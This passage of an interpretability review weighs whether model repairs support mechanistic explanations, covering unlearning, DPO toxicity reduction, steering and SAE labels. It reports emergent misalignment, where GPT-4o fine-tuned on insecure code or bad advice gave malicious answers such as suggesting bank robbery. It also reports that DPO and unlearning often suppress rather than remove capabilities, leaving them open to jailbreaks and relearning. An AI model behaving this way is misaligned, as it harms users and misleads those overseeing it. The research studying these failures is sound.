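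These checks make removal a better test of location than correction is. Hase and colleagues found that researchers can insert a new answer at almost any layer. An explanation that names the source of a fact makes the riskier prediction that an edit at the source will pass both checks and an equally large edit elsewhere will not.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this prediction. Earlier work had suggested that models recall an athlete's sport in two stages. In the *lookup* stage, MLPs in the early layers add the sport to the internal state at the athlete's name. In the *read-out* stage, later parts of the model move this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. An edit to the read-out stage could change the answer while the early layers still supply the old sport, and the model might then produce the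 old sport by another route when the question is asked in a new format.

Causal tracing and similar methods rate parts of a model by how much they affect the output. Guo and colleagues argue that these methods therefore tend to select parts that read information out, and that localization helps only if it finds the source of that information. If they are right, Hase and colleagues' negative result is evidence against causal tracing but not against localization in general.

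They used three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup stage for sports, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the others. They also used CounterFact, a set of more varied facts. Its answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so they instead found the parts of the model that act directly on the answer, then traced back to the MLPs that supply those parts. In both cases they fine-tuned only the chosen parts, using a loss with one term for the facts to change, one for the facts to keep and one for ordinary text.

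One task was to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows the percentage of correct answers afterwards. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Parts trained | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 |
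| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 |

The second format is necessary because a model edited using attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, never gave the right sport in the original format but still picked it in 76.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup MLPs instead prevented this.

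Training the whole model also prevented it, without any localization. The lookup edit scored lower, but its 11.0 per cent is well below what guessing would give, so the model has probably learned to avoid the answer "basketball" rather than simply lost the information. The lower score therefore doesn't show a more thorough removal. The lookup edit did have slightly smaller side effects, scoring 61.3 per cent on a general knowledge test compared with 59.5 for the whole-model edit.

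The random parts are not a fair control, since training them barely reduced accuracy even in the original format. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which parts they trained, but they gave the random parts the settings they had tuned for causal tracing. As with Wang and Veitch's random heads, the failure may be due to a poor edit rather than a poor location.

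Their best evidence comes from a task in which they edited models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. Only the lookup edits carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the rest. Up to 63 per cent of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits.

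The relearning result is weaker than this comparison suggests. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to random parts as "competitive" with lookup edits on the same test. The gap may therefore exist because causal tracing did unusually badly rather than because lookup edits did unusually well. The other tasks did not distinguish between the methods. When they changed every player of one sport to golf, all the edited models relearned completely, because half the players were enough to reveal the pattern. On CounterFact, no more than 7 per cent of the answers returned after any edit.

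They also used probes to look for the old sport inside the edited models. Early-layer probes could still recover it almost perfectly after edits guided by output effects, and recovered it least after lookup edits. This follows partly from the design. A change to a late layer can't affect the state in earlier layers, so wherever causal tracing had picked late layers, the early probes were bound to find the old sport. The researchers had also chosen the lookup layers because probes begin to succeed there.

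### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researcher edited the wrong one. Several newer studies avoid this problem by planting facts in weights the researchers choose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used 4,000 questions about invented authors. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on 90 per cent of the questions, updating all the weights. They then trained the models on the other 10 per cent, updating only a random tenth of the MLP *value vectors* (each neuron's output weights). Finally, they made the models unlearn this second set of facts by changing either the value vectors that held them or a different random tenth.

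Unlearning usually damages other knowledge too, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary point can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted forgetting against retention over the whole process and measured the area under the curve. With one common unlearning method in Llama, the area was 0.619 for the right location and 0.625 for the wrong one. They tested four methods in two models on two measures, and none of the 16 differences was significant (all p-values were above 0.3). They ran each comparison only five times, so they could have missed a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

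Unlearning methods train on the model's final answers, which may be too indirect for them to benefit from a good location. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained the chosen region to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. This worked about as well in the wrong region as in the right one.

So a researcher can make a model stop giving a fact by changing weights that don't store it. But the main comparisons did not test relearning. An edit in the wrong place may only cancel the stored fact's effect, and further training could disturb that cancellation and bring the fact back.

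Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested durability directly. They planted email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights. They chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

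After unlearning, they gave each weight a score $s$ for how strongly the method had changed it, and computed

$$P(s_{\text{target}} > s_{\text{other}}),$$

the probability that a random weight holding the target facts scores higher than a random weight elsewhere. A value of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best existing method they tried, reached only 0.515, yet it stopped the model from giving the addresses nearly as well as an "oracle" method did. The researchers had told the oracle which weights to change, and it scored 0.915.

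They then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the least and SimNPO somewhat more. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which localize before they edit, leaked a large share.

This supports the idea that changing the right weights makes removal last, but SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage on email addresses may not come from location alone. A matched control would apply the oracle's objective to an equal number of wrong weights.

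*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without planting anything. It identifies vectors that encode particular concepts in the weights of two open models, and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

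Even when researchers know where a fact is stored, editing somewhere else may work better. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B and built a score that almost perfectly identified the weights holding them (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). They then compared two ways of unlearning each fact: changing the model's own weights and training a small low-rank addition to them. The low-rank addition worked better for 35 of 36 facts, so the storage location predicted the better method for only 17, which is about chance.

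Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights by the predicted effect of the update. If $u_g$ is the part of a proposed unlearning step that falls on a group of weights $g$, and $\nabla_g \ell$ is the gradient of some loss $\ell$ for that group, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla_g \ell,\; u_g \rangle.$$

They compute this for the facts to forget and for the behaviour to protect, and prefer groups that help with forgetting without harming the protected behaviour. The step $u_g$ depends on the training objective, so the best weights to change do too. When they selected equal numbers of weights for two closely related objectives, only about 14 per cent of all the weights selected were chosen for both. Changing the objective doesn't change where a fact is stored, so the best place to edit can't simply be where the fact is.

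Qian and colleagues' results also imply that, on a dataset about invented authors, choosing weights at random did better than seven of nine other selection methods under both objectives. Lee and colleagues had found the same for all three localization methods they tried. Neither comparison tested whether the forgetting would last.

Unlearning also depends on how much the target shares with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and algorithms fixed. Removing the target did less damage to other knowledge in models with less entangled representations, under all three algorithms tested.

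These results conflict less once we separate several meanings of "where a fact is". It can mean a layer where a probe can read the fact, a layer where intervening changes the answer, or a layer whose weights can be trained alone to change the answer lastingly. In the planted cases, it can also mean the weights that changed when the model learned the fact, which researchers know. Guo and colleagues chose where to edit using evidence that the model represents a sport in certain layers. This worked better than causal tracing, though it was not guaranteed to.

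An edit that makes a model forget something therefore supports a claim about where it was stored only if the forgetting persists after attempts to make the model relearn it, and the forgetting caused by equally well-trained edits elsewhere does not. The results for email addresses come closest to meeting both conditions.

### How training makes a model less toxic

Developers also try to remove tendencies, such as writing abusive text. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues argued that DPO reduces toxicity by teaching the model to bypass the neurons that promote toxic words, making them less active but leaving them in place. This would help explain why users can still get toxic text out of such models with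 jailbreaks.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the reduction those neurons account for. Andrew Lee is a co-author of this paper too. In each of four models, they picked the 256 neurons whose output aligned best with a probe for toxicity. They gave these neurons the average activity they had after DPO, left the rest of the original model alone and measured toxicity on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke it. If $T$ is the toxicity score, the share that the neurons explain is

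$$\frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share explained | Four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 |

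The toxic neurons do contribute, at least in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral. Someone who dampened them in GPT-2 and saw toxicity fall could have claimed a successful repair that confirmed the explanation. Only comparison with the full effect of DPO shows that about three-quarters of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from outside these neurons.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO makes small changes to the activity of almost all MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these changes reduce toxicity, and the others increase it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose changes reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron pushes towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups (last column) reproduced most or all of the effect of DPO.

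This is good evidence that the reduction is widely distributed, but weaker evidence that the four groups are the right explanation. The researchers had selected neurons whose changes reduced toxicity and left out those whose changes increased it, so a large drop was likely. They also used this account to design an editing method that uses no activity from a DPO-trained model, which makes it a more independent test. At one setting, the method matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models, though a measure of language quality fell somewhat further than with DPO.

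Yang and colleagues' experiments still support the original paper's broader point that DPO suppresses toxicity without removing the parts of the model that can produce it. What each neuron writes to the internal state barely changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between before and after. But the original paper wrongly attributed most of the suppression to a small set of neurons.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly malicious

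Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI researchers found that training on bad advice about a single topic has the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

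In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most during the bad training, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment.

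The researchers had searched for features that control misalignment, so finding one is only modest evidence that it normally causes the behaviour. The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad. Those models still scored zero on the misalignment test, but models trained on larger shares of bad data did become misaligned. This early warning is better evidence, because the search had not selected the feature for it.

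Wang and colleagues also repaired the misaligned model without using the explanation. They fine-tuned it for 35 steps, with four examples of good behaviour per step. Training on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

If such light training on an unrelated topic fixes the problem, the problem is easy to fix, and successful steering is weaker evidence about the feature. But the result is also compatible with the persona explanation, because if bad training strengthens one general persona, training on good examples from any topic might weaken it. Measuring the feature's activity during retraining would help decide between these interpretations. If the persona explanation is right, activity should fall along with the misalignment, whichever topic the good examples cover.

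Neither repair shows that the capability has gone. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining on health advice nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. A relearning test would train the repaired model on a little insecure code again and check whether misalignment returns faster than it first appeared.

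The steering result extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their normal rates.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested prevention and removal separately in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any bad training, Nadaf had the model read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The main directions in which the model's internal states differed between the two prompts formed a small "persona subspace". Adding a vector from this subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned,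 while a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

Removing the subspace from the model's internal state throughout training on narrow bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because Nadaf had chosen the subspace before the misalignment existed. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Without the subspace, it may have been unable to learn any bad character, so the result doesn't isolate why narrow training causes broader misalignment.

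Removing the same subspace after training, while the model ran, eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to make the removal permanent by editing the weights that write to the subspace. The behaviour still came back with a push of the same strength as in the unedited model, whereas a successful edit should have made a stronger push necessary. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97 per cent of them lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

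The subspace therefore seems necessary for the misalignment to form but accounts for only part of it afterwards. Training may have created other ways to produce the same behaviour, or removing the subspace at run time may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

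## What a failed repair says about the explanation

Nadaf's attempt to remove the persona subspace from a finished model mostly failed, and the measurements could not show why. The reason a repair failed is often unclear. If a successful repair is evidence for an explanation, a failed one must be evidence against it, but it is usually weaker evidence, because a repair can fail even when the explanation is true.

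Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a model's internal state represents how urgent a medical message is. The researcher pushes the state along that direction to correct missed emergencies, and the model still misses them. There are four possible causes:

- The explanation is false, and the direction represents something else, such as the length of the message.
- The information is present, but the model doesn't use it when it writes an answer.
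- The intervention is too crude. It may be too weak, or it may disturb other things the model needs.
- The fault lies outside the part studied, perhaps in the surrounding software or in the way the researcher scores the answers.

Only a false explanation makes the claim about the direction wrong. Suppose the claim is true, but the repair works only if the model uses the direction, the push is precise enough and the fault lies there. If each of these is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the repair has a 34 per cent chance of success. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance if the claim is false. A success then raises a reader's confidence from 50 to 87 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 41:

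$$\frac{P(\text{failure if true})}{P(\text{failure if false})} = \frac{1 - 0.7^3}{0.95} \approx 0.69.$$

If the researcher can first raise each of the three probabilities to 95 per cent, a failed repair lowers the reader's confidence in the explanation to 13 per cent.

### Medical hazards that a model failed to report

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's errors on 400 short patient messages and notes. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the rest came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

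Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent). Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 (35 per cent). A probe of Qwen's internal state had an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, meaning that it scored a random hazard higher than a random harmless case 98.2 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points between knowledge and action, but they get it by subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC, and the two measure different things. The gap is still large on plain accuracy, with the probe correct on 96 per cent of the cases and Qwen's answers correct on 70 per cent.

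They then tried four methods. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 SAE features to their average values in detected hazards. They also computed the direction from Qwen's average state on missed hazards to its average state on detected ones and added it at layer 22 in one experiment and layer 23 in another. The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by the physician.

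| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
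| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that the models hold near-perfect knowledge that current methods cannot reliably turn into correct answers. But the four methods probably failed for different reasons.

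The attempt to repair Steerling through its concepts most likely failed because the explanation behind it was false. If Steerling missed hazards because its hazard concepts were too weak, switching them off should have made its performance worse. Yet this was the best of the fixed settings, and it did no better than switching off random concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activity of the chosen concepts averaged 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so there was almost no difference to repair. Many of the changes may also be noise. Basu and colleagues mention making the answers deterministic only for the experiments at layers 22 and 23. If Steerling's answers were random samples, asking again would change many of them without any steering. A model that detects each hazard with a probability of 36 per cent would, on a second run, catch 36 per cent of its earlier misses and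 lose 64 per cent of its earlier detections. With random concepts switched off, Steerling caught 31 per cent of its earlier misses and lost 62 per cent of its earlier detections.

The SAE intervention was too crude to test the explanation. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, too many to give the short list of concepts that makes an SAE useful. The researchers also linked 3,695 features to hazards, and changing 20 of them would leave most of the hazard signal in place.

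They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But no score changed in any condition, and replacing the state with an imperfect reconstruction should have altered at least a few answers, even with random features, so the edit may never have reached the model. They could not check this because they had no case in which the same procedure was known to work.

The direction at layer 23 partly worked. At strength 5, it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it corrected. The strongest push tested did best, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for a random control at that strength. An even stronger push might have done better. They also tested the direction on the same cases they had used to compute it, and they don't report whether it caused false alarms on harmless messages. The direction also differed from the one that separates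 hazards from harmless cases, with a cosine similarity of only 0.50 between the two. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Qwen uses the hazard signal.

Some of the model's recorded failures were scoring errors. The scoring program looked for set phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, Qwen detected 72.9 per cent of the hazards, so at least 40 of its 79 recorded misses had been scored wrongly. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw affects the original and steered answers equally. But an intervention cannot repair an answer that was already right, and a change in wording alone could count as a correction.

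The probe may not have detected knowledge of hazards either. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. Classifying every physician-written case as a hazard and every real message as harmless would be right 80 per cent of the time. The probe also did nearly as well at the first layer (96.4 per cent) as at the best one, so it may have relied on vocabulary or writing style. Training and testing it only on the physician's cases would remove the difference in source.

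### Information that is present but has little effect

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 provides a better example of unused information. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated scenes that had an obstacle in the car's lane with otherwise identical scenes that had none. A probe of the model's visual state detected the obstacle almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it.

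Cercola and colleagues then tested what controlled the plan. On real driving clips, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. To find out whether the model could produce a safe plan, they left its weights unchanged and pushed each path away from the obstacle while the model was generating it. When they used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5 per cent. At new sites, they read the position from the model's own visual state, and the share fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent when they supplied the exact position.

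So the information was there and the model could brake, but the two were only weakly connected, since the model slowed down only a little for a stopped car. A repair that only made the obstacle easier to recognize would probably have failed, just as correcting the agent's belief about ambiguity had almost no effect on its needless questions. Neither failure would show that the probe was wrong.

Models sometimes do use the information they represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examined SAE features in another driving planner. Amplifying features that became more active when the researchers added a stop sign, a pedestrian or a red light tended to make the car brake harder.

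A probe that finds the right answer when the model gives the wrong one is weaker evidence of unused information than it seems. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of such cases, and the paper calls the information "present but not used". But suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 45 per cent and the right one 40 per cent. A probe could pick out the right answer because it was a close second. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared decoders trained on a model's final state with decoders trained on its scores for the candidate answers. On errors late in training, the final-state decoders did no better, so there was no sign that the model had discarded information before choosing an answer.

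### Why the best direction to read is not the best one to push

Even when a model does use the information, a probe may point in a poor direction for steering. Suppose a state contains two numbers, $(c+n,\, n)$. Here $c$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $n$ is irrelevant variation, such as the effect of writing style. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first:

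$$(c+n) - n = c.$$

The probe's weights are therefore (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so the direction between their averages is (1, 0). If the rest of the model uses only the first number, a push of length one along (1, 0) raises that number by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe's weights raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second number. The probe uses the second number to cancel the noise, but changing that number doesn't help the repair.

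In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models by moving gradually from a probe-like direction to the difference between the averages. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed ordinary text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was.

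For sentiment, the best probe direction steered the model about as well as the difference between averages did, but for truthfulness it had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect. Steering along a probe's weights may therefore fail because the direction was poorly chosen, even if the model uses the concept.

### Directions that track correct reasoning

Choosing a better direction doesn't always help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to reach a target by combining numbers from a set of six, and it can go back when it gets stuck. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75.

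Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the working. Nwadike and colleagues then steered attention heads in three ways and compared the model's answers on 256 puzzles with and without steering. Steering with the difference between averages corrected five answers and spoiled four. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven. Vectors trained to make the right final answer more likely corrected five and spoiled three. Steering more often mainly spoiled more answers. They could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

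Steering may have failed to improve accuracy because a signal for being on the right track doesn't identify which move to make. Multiplying 10 by 50 works in the puzzle above, but other puzzles have different numbers and need different moves, so the same vector can't supply the right move for each. It could still help by making the model give up bad attempts sooner. Steering did change how often the model went back, but accuracy didn't improve. The probe also did best late in the working, when much of the answer was already settled.

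Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a better-controlled test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using medical exam questions that the model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors 71.6 per cent of the time, modestly better than the 66.7 per cent it would get by always choosing the more common kind.

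Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. One of the main targeted versions changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The interventions clearly affected the model, because between 38 and 56 per cent of its answers changed in the conditions Liu examined in detail. The same code also changed how often the model refused requests, a behaviour that researchers already knew how to steer.

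These checks make it unlikely that the steering code was broken, but a fixed direction may still have been too crude. The direction for these errors overlapped heavily with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had little effect. Liu suggests that the error signal is mixed up with information the model needs, but grants that the direction might be part of correct reasoning. A small trained network that could change each state differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. This is some evidence that the fixed directions were too crude, though the network may have learned something new, as trained edits at random heads can.

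*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its author first checked that steering at zero strength left the text unchanged and that the effect grew with strength, then tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction. Steering changed the outputs, but not as intended. The tests were small, so they add only a little to Liu's result.

### Features with the wrong labels

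Sometimes an intervention works well even though the explanation behind it is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied automatically labelled SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

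If someone suppressed this feature to stop a model from talking about coffee, the model might still write about espresso. That failure would count against the feature's label but not against the claim that the feature affects the output. Ronge and colleagues could tell that the label was the problem here because the feature's response to text matched its effect on the output.

Labels were unreliable in other ways too. A feature labelled as referring to climate change was active on 96.67 per cent of tokens, and three features in different layers had the same coffee label but different steering effects. Even when a label seemed suitable, it gave no guide to the steering strength needed. At strength 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model discussed tennis only at strength 2. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the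 problems are. Lee and colleagues add that a feature for refusing requests, found in chat text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A feature's label can also be accurate at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled as representing statements such as "I am an AI". Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature should have produced more of them, but at high strength they disappeared. At half that strength, the model sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead. Much of the text was already repetitive at that point, so part of the change was damage to the model's output. The researchers found a cleaner switch in behaviour in a Gemma model.

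Suppressing one feature may fail because others can take its place, much as backup heads do. In one experiment, suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at once filled some of them with placeholder text. A strict automatic check found this in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that disturbed the internal state equally. A researcher who had tested the features one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered for these tasks.

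### How the three views treat failure

Anyone who counts a successful repair as evidence for an explanation has to accept that a failed repair weakens it somewhat, and can't blame every failure on the tools. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work that hasn't yet led to any action, and point out that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses. On that view, an explanation that nobody has tried to use is untested, but one that repeatedly fails fair tests should lose support. Steerling's hazard concepts failed a reasonably fair test, while Qwen's SAE features did not get one.

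Critics who say that a successful repair shows only control can't consistently treat every failed repair as proof of misunderstanding. If a researcher can understand where a model stores a fact without knowing the best place to edit it, the explanation may still be correct when an edit there fails. When a well-run repair attempt fails, it refutes the claim that the kind of change tested, made to that part of the model, controls the behaviour. Liu's result, for example, refutes this claim for fixed directions and the type of medical error studied, but it doesn't show that the probe was wrong.

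For someone interested only in results, the failed method is not worth using, but the information may still be useful. Liu used a different probe to decide which answers to trust. The model's accuracy was 72.3 per cent on the 60 per cent of questions where this probe was most confident, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Taking the most common of ten answers to each question gave about the same accuracy on the full set, but took ten times as much computation. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag cases for a person to review. The probe would first need to tell hazards from harmless messages when both come from the same source.

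### When a failure refutes an explanation

Suppose a researcher claims that Qwen misses hazards because its state at layer 23 is too far towards the "missed" end of some direction. A failed repair refutes this claim only if the researcher has ruled out other causes of the failure. They should first read the supposed misses to make sure they are real errors, and show that the same code can change a behaviour known to respond to steering. They should also check that the edit moves the state to where it normally is for detected hazards, and that other parts of the model don't compensate for the edit.

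The claim also has to predict how many errors the repair will correct, and the test has to be large enough to detect that number. Correcting none of 79 misses rules out a true success rate above about 5 per cent, provided the intervention was working. That result would refute a prediction that the repair corrects half the misses, but not a prediction that it corrects one in fifty.

Finally, the researcher should train the edit at the predicted place, to give the explanation its best chance. Success is weak evidence for the explanation, since trained edits also worked at about 21 per cent of Wang and Veitch's random heads, but failure is much stronger evidence against it. Suppose a trained edit at one head has a 95 per cent chance of success if the explanation is correct, and the same 21 per cent chance as at a random head if it is wrong. A failure then multiplies the odds that the explanation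 is correct by 0.05/0.79, which lowers a reader's confidence from 50 to 6 per cent. Nwadike and colleagues came close to this test when they trained vectors to produce the right answer and still saw no consistent improvement. But they added the same vector to every puzzle, so the failure is evidence against a fixed direction for correct reasoning, not against a repair that adapts to each puzzle.

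## Which controls make a repair good evidence

Researchers can use several controls to test whether a repair would have worked even if the explanation behind it were wrong. Each control makes a particular rival explanation less likely, so a repair that passes several may still have a rival explanation that none of them tested.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran most of the controls on one kind of error. Language models sometimes write one wrong sign in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. Qwen2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it had written a minus where a plus belonged. In all five models they studied, the sign was usually settled in the last quarter of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues computed a direction for "minus" and subtracted it at some of these layers just before the model wrote the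 sign. On held-out integration problems, this changed 13 of Llama-3.3-70B's 14 wrong minuses. In Phi-4 it changed only 10 of 281 across both tasks, although the sign seemed just as well localized there.

### Making a different change

A trained edit may succeed because training can fix the failure from almost anywhere in the model. To test this, the researcher repeats the repair at other sites with the same data, objective and number of adjustable weights, and tunes each site separately because tuning can change the result a lot. When Guo and colleagues edited the lookup MLPs to change 16 facts in Gemma-7B, the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep ranged from 69.8 to 98.0 per cent, depending only on the learning rate. If the repair involves no training, such as setting neurons to zero, the researcher only needs to do the same to equally active neurons elsewhere.

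The error may also be fragile, so that any large disturbance removes it. The researcher can check this by applying random directions of the same size at the same place. In the sign experiments, random directions changed 1 of 923 signs, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the results. But the control has to move the model as far as the repair does. In the study of needless questions, the random directions moved it less than the repair did. The random features in that study's SAE analysis also fell short, because Zavattari and colleagues tested them on cases where the features were inactive.

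A repair can easily outperform even a well-matched random direction, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction hardly overlaps with any direction the model uses. A meaningful direction that should be irrelevant is a harder test. The study of needless questions used the style direction for this purpose.

### Reversing the repair and limiting its size

A researcher can test whether a repair overpowered or bypassed the cause of a failure by copying the changed part's state from a failing run into a successful one and checking whether the failure appears, as in the Sydney case.

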